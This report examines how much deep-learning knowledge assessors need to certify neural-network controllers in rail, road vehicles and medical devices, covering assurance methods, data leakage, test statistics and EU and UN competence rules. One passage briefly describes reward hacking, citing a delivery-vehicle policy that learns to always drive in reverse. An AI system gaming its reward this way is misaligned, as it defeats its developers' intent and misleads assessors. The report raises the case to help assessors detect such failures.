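# How much deep-learning literacy a domain expert needs to certify a learned controller

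## What has to be judged before a learned controller is approved

A learned controller is a control system in which a neural network trained on data determines all of the behaviour, or a part of it that matters for safety. Examples include camera systems that brake a train for a person on the track, networks that steer automated cars, and software that works out drug doses for intensive-care patients. Before such a system enters service, someone examines the evidence for its safety and certifies that it is safe enough for a stated use. That person is often a domain expert, meaning an expert in the system being controlled or in its use, such as a rail signalling engineer, a vehicle safety engineer or a physician, who may never have trained a neural network. Whether this lack of experience matters depends on what the evidence looks like and how it can mislead.

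### Behaviour that comes from data

For a programmed controller, engineers write requirements and then source code that meets them, so a reviewer can check each piece of code against the requirement it serves. A reviewer can't do this with a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that are set by training. In supervised learning, the most common form of training, developers collect pairs of inputs and correct answers, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the network's function h gives answers close to the correct ones. The aim is for h to work on new inputs too, which is called generalisation. One high-definition camera frame holds more than six million numbers, so no collection comes near to covering the possible inputs.

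Reinforcement learning suits control tasks and needs no list of correct answers. The network, called the policy, tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts it to collect more of a numerical reward that the developers define.

*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) explains why established software checks work poorly on neural networks. Nobody can trace a network's parameters back to requirements or review them by reading them. Safety standards also call for evidence that tests have exercised every part of the code, but a network's code has such a simple flow that a single random input can run most of it, so high coverage means very little.

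Functional safety, the discipline of preventing harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems, distinguishes random hardware faults, such as a failed component, from systematic faults, which lie in the design. Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024) explain in *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* that a second, identical channel protects against random hardware faults but gives little protection against systematic ones. A trained network's mistakes are systematic, so two copies of it will miss the same person in the same picture.

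The evidence that remains to be judged is indirect and covers where the data came from, how the training went, and what the tests found. Developers assemble this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Who signs what

The developer collects the data, trains the network and runs the first tests. The developer also signs the development log and the internal test results, vouching that the team built the model as recorded and that it reached the recorded scores.

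An internal safety engineer usually works for the same company but starts from the hazards rather than the network. The engineer signs the safety case, vouching for the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable if the stated requirements hold and the evidence is sound.

An independent assessor, who has not helped build the controller, reads the safety case, asks for whatever is missing and signs a report on whether the evidence supports the claim. For road vehicles, a technical service does this work on behalf of a type-approval authority. For many medical devices in the European Union, a notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose, does the assessment and also issues the certificate. The law on what assessors must know differs between these sectors.

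The approving authority signs the legal permission, and if it relies on the assessor's report, its decision will have the same gaps as the report. For a mainline train in the EU, the vehicle's subsystems must meet the essential legal requirements, work together and be safely integrated, and the vehicle must suit the network it runs on (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025, *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*). A vision system that detects obstacles also falls under the EU's common safety method, which offers three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: following a code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one proven in use, or estimating the risk explicitly.

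### The evidence, stage by stage

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a usable guide to what a machine learning safety case contains. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues first published it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) restates it with a running example, a network that finds stop signs for an automated car. At each of the method's six stages, a person who knows the road or the railway can see some defects, and a person who knows how networks learn can see others.

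Scoping, the first stage, starts from the hazards of the whole system and settles which safety requirements the network must meet. Thomas and Conrad's safety goals for driverless trains include recognizing people in the suction area beside a moving train. If the hazard list left those people out, a rail engineer would notice, and knowledge of machine learning would not help. Deep-learning knowledge matters when the requirements are divided among components. Hawkins and colleagues accept less demanding requirements for the network where a component without machine learning provides a backup. Developers may want the same allowance when the backup is a second network. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), on driverless freight trains, relies on redundant channels whose failures are statistically independent. Two independent detectors that each miss 1 obstacle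 in 100 would both miss only 1 in 10,000. But two networks trained on the same recordings are likely to miss the same kinds of obstacle, so the true figure could be much closer to 1 in 100.

Stage two turns the requirements into quantities that testers can measure. The car in the example must detect stop signs on its path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. The 80-metre figure rests on assumptions about top speed and worst-case braking, and a vehicle engineer can see whether they hold on a wet road. Paterson and colleagues then express the requirement as a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors. They add that developers must justify the threshold. A specialist can see why, because a detector with no false alarms can score 0.90 while missing 10% of the signs, twice as many as the requirement allows.

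In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example for the automotive specification on AI safety, Hawkins (2025) points out that the camera delivers many frames of each sign, so the car has several chances to recognize it. At 95%, the network would miss three frames in a row only once in 8,000 times if misses were independent. But successive frames of one dirty sign are almost the same picture, so the network will tend to miss all of them or none.

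Setting the target takes domain knowledge. The human train driver is one possible reference, but the figures for drivers vary widely. According to Thomas and Conrad, simply assuming one error per thousand hours leads to demanding targets. Yet Tagiew and Balaji cite accident statistics in which drivers could avoid only about 28% of collisions in good visibility and 12% in all conditions. Their own dataset has 711 measurements from a simulator, where drivers had been told to sound the horn at orange or brown cubes on or beside the track. A driver who expects a cube every few minutes is probably quicker than one who has met no obstacle for years, and Tagiew and Balaji consider simulator studies less realistic for this sort of reason.

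Stage three covers the data, which should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete for the operating domain, that is, the conditions in which the controller is meant to work. In the example, the car will drive in Britain but the stop-sign images come from Germany, and anyone who knows British roads can pick out the signs that do not belong.

Data leakage is much harder to see. It occurs when test data, or something very close to them, have also been used in training, so the test partly measures memory. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, measured the effect on driving images from Volvo Cars. They trained an object detector on five driving sequences and tested it on two others, where its recall, the share of objects it found, was 0.469. When they replaced some of the training images with copies of 10% of the test images,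 recall on the same test rose to 0.563. With all the test images copied, it reached 0.800. An assessor who receives only the final score cannot tell whether leakage has raised it.

Leakage seldom involves exact copies. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) found images shared between the training and test sets of every dataset it examined, with identical images mostly under 3% and near-identical ones reaching 7%. The way developers split the data can make leakage far worse. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a dataset of data-centre hardware images, a random split would leave 75% of the test images with a near-duplicate in the training set. Keeping each group of near-duplicates on the same side of the split reduces that to zero. Specialists make this mistake too. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard test bed for time-series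 methods, and found that in 41 of them the test set was not independent of the training set. Sixty-five datasets lacked the information needed to check whether the sources were kept apart.

In stage four, the team documents the type of network, the training settings and the candidates it tried. Several candidates may pass, and the team then chooses between them by weighing missed obstacles against false alarms. A rail engineer can object to a choice that brakes too readily, because an unjustified emergency stop is itself a hazard. A specialist looks for shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not in use. For example, if every training picture of a person on the track came from one test site with a distinctive signal mast, the network could learn to detect the mast instead of the person and still score well on any test filmed there. Policies trained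 by reinforcement learning have a related defect called reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery vehicle that learns to always drive in reverse.

To look for shortcuts, developers often produce an explanation of why the model gave an output. For images, this is commonly a heat map that marks the influential regions. The explanation comes from a separate calculation made afterwards, and its faithfulness, meaning how far it reflects what the model actually computed, has to be judged separately. It takes some understanding of how a heat map is made to know whether one centred on the person would have looked different had the network relied on the mast. Someone without that understanding would still find the map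 reassuring.

In stage five, a separate team verifies the finished model on data that the developers have not had. Paterson and colleagues want these data to be deliberately hard. Domain experts contribute combinations that trouble human drivers, such as fog together with a half-hidden sign in poor light, and would notice if these were missing. The defect that takes deep-learning knowledge to notice may be in how a mathematical proof is interpreted. Formal verification can show that no disturbance below a certain size changes the network's answer on a given set of images. This result holds only for those images and one mathematical model of fog, but an inexperienced reader could take it for a guarantee about real fog.

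Separate verification can reveal failures that developers' tests miss. Imrie and colleagues, who adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning, tested a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or lingering in unsafe zones. It passed random trials run by both the developers and the verifiers, but failed when the verifiers started it close to the obstacle.

| | Requirement | Developers, 1,000 random trials | Verifiers, 500 random trials | Verifiers, 250 starts near the obstacle |
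|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in unsafe zones | no more than 20 steps | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average |
| Hits the obstacle | no more than 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 57% to 63%, so the developers' result is weak evidence that the controller meets the first requirement, and the later 57.6% is not clear evidence that it fails. The limit on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the tests report an average, and many missions could exceed 20 steps even when the average is 16. Noticing the first problem takes a little statistics, but anyone who remembers what the requirement was for can notice the second.

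In stage six, the team installs the network in the real system. The onboard computer may need a compressed version of the network, with its parameters stored at lower precision, and a specialist will ask whether the team repeated the tests on that version. Domain experts catch hazards that arise in use. Paterson and colleagues mention a decision-support system for prostate cancer that correctly flagged cancer but marked too little of the tissue, a danger that was absent from the original analysis and was discovered in use. Distribution shift also becomes visible at this stage, meaning that the inputs in use differ from those in training because the season, the camera or the surroundings have changed.

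No project has yet resolved every AI safety concern for a driverless train. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes safe.trAIn, a German research project that wrote an example safety case for a regional train and worked through a list of 22 AI-specific safety concerns. Its process requires an independent assessment of the safety case before a train enters operation. The project could not demonstrate a sufficient remedy for four of the concerns: the gap between synthetic and real data, unreliability in rare cases, uncertainty in the model's outputs, and drift in the data over time. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which describes the project's method, had already named problems with synthetic data as one of three especially critical concerns for the same train. An assessor would have to decide what to do about such unresolved concerns, which are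 easy to overlook when the safety case appears complete.

### Four levels of deep-learning literacy

Hawkins and colleagues expect users of AMLAS to have a "basic understanding" of machine learning, safety engineering and autonomous systems. That requirement is imprecise, so this report uses its own scale, given below, which isn't drawn from any standard. It grades deep-learning literacy (knowledge of how neural networks are trained and tested, and how they fail) by what a person can do with the evidence.

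| Level | What a person at this level can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Knowing the terms | Explain training data, test data, leakage, shortcut and distribution shift, and follow a discussion between specialists |
| 2. Reading the evidence | Take a test report and work out what the team measured, on which data, against which requirement, and how much certainty the number of tests allows |
| 3. Questioning the evidence | Give a specific reason why a correct figure might not support the claim, and name the document or test that would settle it |
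| 4. Building the system | Train and test a network, reproduce the developer's results, and run checks such as a search for near-duplicates |

The step from level 2 to level 3 corresponds to a distinction in the theory of safety arguments. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in argument templates written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, use the idea of a defeater, a reason why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater, such as "the network missed a person", is a reason to think the claim false. An undercutting defeater, such as "the test pictures resemble the training pictures", is a reason to doubt the claim while leaving open whether it is true. An assessor needs level 3 to think of this undercutting defeater when the report shows no failure. Level 4 does not guarantee level 3, as the leaking datasets above suggest, since people able to build networks had put most of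 them together.

### An invented example: no misses in 3,000

Suppose a company has trained a network to brake a driverless train for obstacles, and reports no misses in 3,000 test encounters. Real projects are close to this. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German programme for digitising the railway, describes two prototype trains being equipped for driverless shunting, without passengers and at up to 40 km/h.

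A record of zero misses is compatible with a miss rate above zero. If the true rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%; at any higher rate, a clean record would be even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 encounters, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. Thomas and Conrad report that safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure on demand an appropriate objective, which the company appears to beat tenfold.

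Suppose the 3,000 encounters are 300 recordings, each cut into ten near-identical clips. A network that handles one clip will almost certainly handle the other nine, so the company has only about 300 independent encounters, and the bound rises to about 1 in 100, which eliminates the tenfold margin. Detecting this problem requires knowing how the clips were made, because test results with no misses cannot show whether misses come in clusters.

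The split between training and test data may also be wrong. If the company divided its clips at random, nearly every test clip comes from a recording that also supplied training clips, and the clean test record largely reflects memorization. Even if only 100 of the 300 recordings overlap in this way, excluding them leaves 200 and raises the bound to about 1.5%, which misses the objective.

A rail engineer with no deep-learning literacy would find other faults. The list of encounters includes adults standing upright, cars and fallen trees, all under an even sky, but no crouching person and no low sun. Size and contrast matter a great deal to human drivers. In German field experiments that Tagiew and Balaji summarise, drivers typically detected a low-contrast panel of 2 square metres at 500 metres and one of 0.4 square metres at 240 metres. A crouching person is a small target, and low sun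 can wash out contrast. Nobody tested whether the camera has the same difficulty, and the calculated bound applies only to the kinds of encounter in the test. To claim a miss rate below 1% for crouching people alone, the company would need 299 independent encounters with them without a miss, roughly as many encounters as its entire test contains.

A specialist who had never worked on a railway might accept that list of encounters without question. The rail engineer might accept the figure of 3,000, and would need level 3 to ask how the clips were cut and divided. Answering that question takes much less deep-learning literacy. A table giving the date, time, train and location of every clip in the training and test sets would expose both problems. The engineer knows the line, and may well notice sooner than the specialist that forty clips show the same curve on the same morning.

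## What the rules require an assessor to know in rail, road vehicles and medical devices

The rules for rail, road vehicles and medical devices do not yet specify how much an assessor must know about deep learning. Road rules describe an assessor's competence in terms of safety standards, rail rules in terms of parts of the railway, and medical-device rules in terms of kinds of device and years of experience. The EU's AI Act requires knowledge of AI, but its requirements will apply to medical devices only from August 2028, and its assessment procedure does not cover cars or trains.

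### Road vehicles in the EU

Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of vehicle in the EU, an approval authority in one member state must approve it, usually based on a technical service's report. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs this examination for fully automated vehicles. Under Annex III, Part 2, point 7.1, assessors must have "the technical and administrative knowledge necessary for such purposes". In particular, they must be competent to assess against ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448, and able to relate the assessment to cybersecurity. They prove this with "appropriate qualifications or other equivalent training records". The clause does not mention machine learning.

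ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, deals with faults. ISO/PAS 21448 deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The regulation's examples include missed detections, fog, shadows and misuse by passengers. A network that overlooks a pedestrian while every component works as designed is a clear case. An assessor trained in ISO/PAS 21448 will therefore ask about missed detections and what causes them, but that training need not cover data leakage.

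An approval authority could read point 7.1 strictly and conclude that the "necessary" knowledge for a car steered by a neural network includes deep learning. Another could accept a functional safety certificate and ask for nothing more, and both would comply. The rule on proof favours the lenient reading, because certificates for the ISO standards are common and easy to check, while no equally established qualification exists for assessing neural networks.

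Under the regulation's template for the assessment report, the technical service reviews the manufacturer's safety analysis, the coverage of its tests and the credibility of its simulation tools. A lack of deep-learning knowledge would matter in this review. The template has no separate heading for training data, although its headings are only a minimum. The authority must also carry out or witness physical tests, such as a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h and a blocked lane. A vehicle engineer can set up these tests and judge the results without knowing that a network is involved.

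The manufacturer has to convince the authority that the vehicle would still be under safe control in conditions that nobody tested. An engineer who has tested a conventional brake at 40 and 60 km/h can usually predict its behaviour at 50, because stopping distance changes smoothly with speed. Nobody can reason this way about a network, which may detect a pedestrian at noon and at dusk but miss the same pedestrian under a street lamp. An assessor therefore needs level 3, the ability to question the evidence, to decide whether the manufacturer's argument holds for the untested cases.

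In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed only a figure and a point about contractors in Annex III, so the clause, point 7.1, remains in the current consolidated version. Elsewhere, the amendment gives authorities more to decide. It prepares for the approval of self-parking cars in unlimited numbers, whereas the earlier scheme allowed at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. For these cars, the manufacturer specifies the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

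Point 7.1 also lags behind the standards. ISO replaced ISO/PAS 21448 with a full standard in 2022. At the end of 2024 it published ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on AI safety in road vehicles, but point 7.1 does not require assessors to know it. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the older standards, and its provisions on safety management are addressed to the organisations that develop AI systems.

### The United Nations rules

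Many vehicle rules originate in Geneva under a 1958 UN agreement, through which countries adopt common regulations and recognise each other's approvals. UN Regulation 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention, has a competence clause worded almost identically to point 7.1. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance that a human must supervise, such as the Tesla system that the Dutch authority has approved, and follows the same model.

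A broader regulation for automated driving systems, UN Regulation 185, is close to adoption. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. Based on the 62 parties in March 2026, blocking it would take 13 objections.

Paragraph 17 of the draft covers the competence of approval authorities. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reproduces reports from the drafting sessions. Switzerland's representative asked whether the paragraph also applies to authorities that only receive approvals from abroad, and the UK's representative answered that it applies only to those that grant them. Countries that recognise an approval will therefore depend on the granting authority's knowledge. Since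 a manufacturer can choose where to apply, the least demanding authority could in practice set the standard for the others.

The assessor's judgement also matters more under Regulation 185 than under older vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs records that the co-chair of the drafting group told delegates the new rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Deciding whether a safety case's argument and evidence are good enough takes more judgement than checking a test result against a fixed threshold. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers also need an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the driving system, and must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible.

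GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement* (2025) records that the parties voted 35 to none in March 2026 to tighten the rules for those who audit such management systems. The change, to Schedule 2 of the agreement, requires technical services that audit or certify management systems to comply with ISO/IEC 17021, the general standard for bodies doing this work. GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026) gives 2 October 2026 as the provisional date of entry into force. Under ISO/IEC 17021, an audit body determines what competence each kind of audit requires, and may add technical experts who work under an auditor's direction. Each technical service must therefore decide for itself what its auditors need to know about a manufacturer that trains neural networks.

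Officials are still settling what assessors will check under Regulation 185. A UK paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists requirements with no matching assessment provision, and the reverse. The guidance document meant to harmonise practice is due for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the qualifications of authorities and technical services remain an open issue in separate talks on replacing physical tests with virtual ones. The UN's working group on AI plans to submit a reference document in June 2027.

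Japan has asked for a discussion of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the entire driving task. Its paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists limited insight into the model's decisions, poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding root causes after an accident. These systems also leave less for a domain engineer to examine. When one component detects objects and another decides how to respond, a vehicle engineer can read the list of detected objects and check whether the car should have braked. An end-to-end system doesn't have to produce such a list, so the assessment depends more on the test design and the data.

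Assessors will also meet unfamiliar statistics. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on indicators for monitoring automated vehicles in service, tested on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an "area under the curve" of 0.883. This means that, given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the indicator will rank the crash as riskier about 88 times in 100. The score does not directly measure how many false alarms the indicator would raise, and because crashes are so rare, most alarms could be false even with a good score. A reader at level 1 could easily mistake 0.883 for 88% accuracy.

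In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no outside assessor has to approve a car before sale and federal law has no equivalent of point 7.1. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is taking comments until July 2027. The update may include chapters on safety cases and safety management.

### Rail

A rail assessor in the EU works under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013, the common safety method for risk assessment. When a company proposes a significant change to the railway, an independent assessment body examines how the company has identified and controlled the risks. Removing the driver and relying on a camera to find people on the track would almost certainly count as significant. The assessment body must gain a "thorough understanding" of the change from the company's documents, which is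 demanding when part of the change is a trained network.

Annex II of the regulation requires the assessment body to know risk management, including standard safety analysis techniques, and to be able to judge safety and quality management systems. The body also needs "all relevant competences" for assessing the parts of the railway that the change affects. Accreditation is likewise divided by area of the railway, such as rolling stock or signalling, and no area is reserved for systems that learn from data. A learned obstacle detector does not fit neatly into any single area, because its camera is part of the vehicle but the driver used to do its task.

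Assessment bodies under EU rail law must also meet ISO/IEC 17020, the general standard for inspection bodies. Its 2012 edition requires inspectors to have relevant knowledge of the technology used to manufacture a product, how people use the product, and the defects that may occur in use. A neural network's manufacturing process is its training, and its defects include shortcuts and sensitivity to distribution shift. On this reading, EU rail law already requires some deep-learning literacy, although the standard was not written with AI in mind. Whether assessors need that literacy in practice depends on whether accreditation bodies ask about it. Schedule 2 of the UN vehicle agreement also cites ISO/IEC 17020, so road authorities could make the same argument.

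The technical standards for rail are similarly general. EN 50129 covers safety cases for electronic signalling systems and provides for an independent safety assessor. EN 50716, the current standard for rail software, describes the assessor's role in more detail and expects competence in the domain and the technologies under assessment. An assessor who knew conventional software well but had never trained a network would meet most of this description, though it would be open to dispute whether they were competent in the "technologies". Britain also has a competency framework for independent safety assessors in all industries, which treats assessment as a separate skill to be combined with domain knowledge.

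Article 13 of Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/763 sets out competences for the staff who assess train operators' applications for safety certificates. These staff examine how a company runs its trains, and the article does not apply to those who assess the controller on board.

### Medical devices

Medical-device law describes the assessor's background more precisely than road or rail law. Annex VII of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) sets minimum qualifications for the people at a notified body who review a product's technical documentation. They need a degree in a relevant subject, such as medicine or engineering, and four years of professional experience with healthcare products or in related work. Two of those years must be in the design, manufacture, testing or use of "the device or technology to be assessed", or in the relevant science.

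The "or" in that phrase leaves open whether the reviewer must know the domain or deep learning. Suppose a company submits an insulin pump in which a neural network sets the dose. A reviewer with two years' experience of conventional insulin pumps could plausibly qualify by knowing the device, and so could one with two years' experience of neural networks in other medical products, by knowing the technology. The regulation does not require the notified body to assign both.

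The notified body must organise the work as a team effort. For each application, it names one person who is responsible for making sure that suitable people carry out each task. Clinicians contribute to the clinical evaluation. The staff who take the final decision on a certificate must have the necessary knowledge "as a group" and must be employees of the notified body, so outside experts can advise on a network but cannot take the final decision.

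A notified body may assess only the kinds of device for which authorities have designated it. The codes for these designations, listed in Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/2185, describe the device, its special characteristics and the technologies used to make it. There are codes for software but none for machine learning. A body designated for infusion devices and software can therefore assess a learned dosing controller without having shown that it can assess a neural network.

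In the United States, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff normally review devices themselves. A lead reviewer can bring in engineers, clinicians, statisticians and software specialists as needed. The law does not require reviewers to know deep learning. The FDA can refer difficult devices to advisory panels, though the agency still makes the decision. The law requires panel members to have "adequately diversified expertise" in fields such as medicine, engineering and the physical sciences.

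### Knowledge of AI as a legal requirement

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the only one of these laws that requires the assessing body to know about AI. Under Article 31(11), a notified body must have permanent access to enough staff with experience and knowledge of the "relevant types of AI systems, data and data computing", and of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk under the Act if a notified body must assess the device and the AI is either a safety component or the device itself.

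The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and added a list of designation codes as Annex XIV. A notified body uses them to specify what it wants to assess. One set of codes refers to product laws, with AIP 0111 for medical devices. Another refers to the technology:

| Code | AI systems covered |
|---|---|
| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, and systems based on search and optimisation |
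| AIH 0201 | Machine learning on structured data |
| AIH 0202 | Machine learning on signals and audio |
| AIH 0203 | Machine learning on text |
| AIH 0204 | Machine learning on images and video |
| AIH 0205 | Systems that learn from their environment |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models |
| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

A network that sets insulin doses from a table of patient data would fall under both AIP 0111 and AIH 0201. If it worked from a continuous sensor signal, AIH 0202 might fit better. A policy trained by reinforcement learning seems to belong under AIH 0205, but the annex is unclear on whether that code covers a policy that stopped learning before the device went on sale.

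The codes divide machine learning by type of data, which makes some sense because leakage between neighbouring video frames is a different problem from leakage between two records of the same patient. But they do not define any level of knowledge. The hope stated in the amendment's recitals is that the codes will make notified bodies "fully competent" for the systems they assess. Whether they do will depend on how closely national authorities examine an applicant's staff, and neither the codes nor Article 31 specifies whether authorities should look for someone who can read a test report or reproduce it.

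Elsewhere, the Act implies a high level of literacy through the powers it gives notified bodies. Under Annex VII, they can access the training, validation and test data where necessary, demand further tests and run tests themselves. As a last resort, they can request access to the trained model. The amended Article 43(3) applies these provisions to medical devices. With the data, a notified body could search for near-duplicates between the training and test sets instead of relying on the developer's description of the split. Someone on its staff would need level 4 to do this, though a domain expert could still say which near-duplicates matter.

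The amendment delays the requirements for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union says the delay is needed because standards and national arrangements for conformity assessment were late. Notified bodies have warned that too few bodies will be designated for the work. In response, the amendment lets them submit a single application where the device law provides for one, and lets bodies already notified under device law assess AI for the time being. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the requirements apply.

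A notified body may use the interim arrangement only if authorities have already checked its compliance with certain parts of Article 31, including the paragraph on knowledge of AI. Its existing notification serves as evidence. But authorities granted many of these notifications under the medical-device codes, which do not mention machine learning. If they accept the old file without further questions, a body could begin assessing learned controllers under the AI Act before anyone has examined its knowledge of them.

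Article 4 of the Act, titled "AI literacy", applies to the companies that provide or use AI systems, not to assessors. It originally required companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, but since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support it. Under the new text, they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". An internal safety engineer can therefore sign the safety case for a learned controller without having to meet any legal minimum of deep-learning literacy.

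A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers auditors who certify a company's AI management system. They must know about AI as well as auditing. Their certificate concerns how the company manages its AI work and does not show that a particular controller is safe.

### Why the AI Act's procedure does not reach vehicles

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. Medical devices are in Section A, where the Act's own requirements and assessment procedure apply alongside the product law. Cars, trains and aircraft are in Section B, and lawmakers left them under their existing approval systems, so a high-risk AI system in a car does not go to a notified body under the AI Act.

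Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions now apply to Section B products, including the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing and the articles that amend the sectoral laws. Those amendments require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new detailed rules for vehicles or trains. The amending articles have applied since 27 July 2026, more than four months after the Commission last changed the rules for automated vehicles.

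The Commission has to take account of Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act (Articles 8 to 15), which covers the AI system, including its risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The knowledge required of notified bodies is in Section 4, under Article 31. A future vehicle regulation could therefore copy every requirement on training data and leave point 7.1 unchanged. Manufacturers would then have to show that their data were suitable, but assessors with no training in machine learning could judge the evidence.

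The July 2026 amendment moves machinery from Section A to Section B, which is why the new product codes begin at AIP 0102. By August 2028, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Section 2 and four other articles of the Act, which do not include Article 31.

### One assessor or several

Most of the rules allow an organisation to spread the required knowledge over several people. The main exception is the EU's clause on automated vehicles, which is ambiguous.

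| Rules | Required knowledge | Machine learning named? | One person or a team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, automated vehicles | Functional safety, safety of the intended functionality, link to cybersecurity | No | Unclear; on a strict reading, every assessor needs all of it |
| UN, audits of vehicle makers' management systems | Whatever the audit body determines under ISO/IEC 17021 | No | Team, with technical experts if needed |
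| EU, rail | Risk management, the affected parts of the railway, management systems | No | Either; the assessment body may be an individual or an organisation |
| EU, medical devices | Degree, four years' experience, two of them with the device, the technology or the relevant science | No | Team; final decision-makers qualify as a group |
| EU, AI in medical devices from August 2028 | Relevant types of AI, data and data computing | Yes | Notified body as a whole |
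| US, medical devices | Expertise chosen for each device | No | Team |

Read strictly, the vehicle clause oddly allows a functional safety engineer who has never heard of data leakage to sign alone, while a machine learning specialist who could find leakage in a test set but has no ISO 26262 qualification could only advise an assessor.

The rules that allow teams specify little about how the members should work together. A notified body could satisfy Article 31 by employing a data scientist to review the model and an engineer to review the hazards, even if neither read the other's part. In the stop-sign example from AMLAS, the person able to spot the German signs might then see only the hazard analysis. Experiments and case reports are needed to establish whether mixed teams find more defects than single experts.

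In a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK and its approval authority consider approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. This would reduce the demand on scarce specialists, because one team could assess the system once and manufacturers could then install it in several types of car without repeating the full assessment. The paper also mentions the risks that companies withhold information from one another and that legal responsibility becomes unclear. For a learned controller, some of the tests would still have to be repeated in each vehicle, because a camera mounted higher on a van than on a small car records the road from a different angle, which is a distribution shift.

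### Naming disciplines or naming the technology

There are good reasons to name established safety disciplines in a competence clause and leave machine learning out. A car that fails to detect a cyclist is equally dangerous whether the fault lies in a trained network or in handwritten code. An assessor who starts from the hazard will examine the whole vehicle, including the brakes and the handover to a human, whereas one chosen for knowledge of neural networks may concentrate on the network.

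Disciplines also change more slowly than technologies. The AI Act's code list already needs a category for emerging technologies, and the Commission can amend the list as the field develops. A driving system built on a general-purpose model could move from the code for images and video to the code for generative AI, even if its task stayed the same. Competence in functional safety would be relevant in both cases. A clause that names particular documents has less of this advantage, as the outdated reference to ISO/PAS 21448 shows.

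A further reason is that an authority can check a functional safety qualification, and enough people hold one to staff the technical services. If a clause required "knowledge of machine learning" and no accepted test for it existed, a short online course might be enough to comply, and the requirement would then add very little to the assessment. A strict requirement could leave a country with almost nobody able to sign.

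The argument against relying on disciplines alone is that an assessor could correctly apply some of their methods, such as code review and coverage testing, to a neural network and still learn almost nothing about it.

The strength of this objection depends on how much of an assessor's training carries over, and a good deal of it should. Functional safety engineers learn to distrust redundant channels that share a cause of failure, and the same reasoning applies to networks or test clips that share recordings. They are less likely to know that the shared cause may be how somebody divided a dataset. Teaching an experienced safety engineer to ask about that division should take far less time than teaching a machine learning specialist the hazards of a railway.

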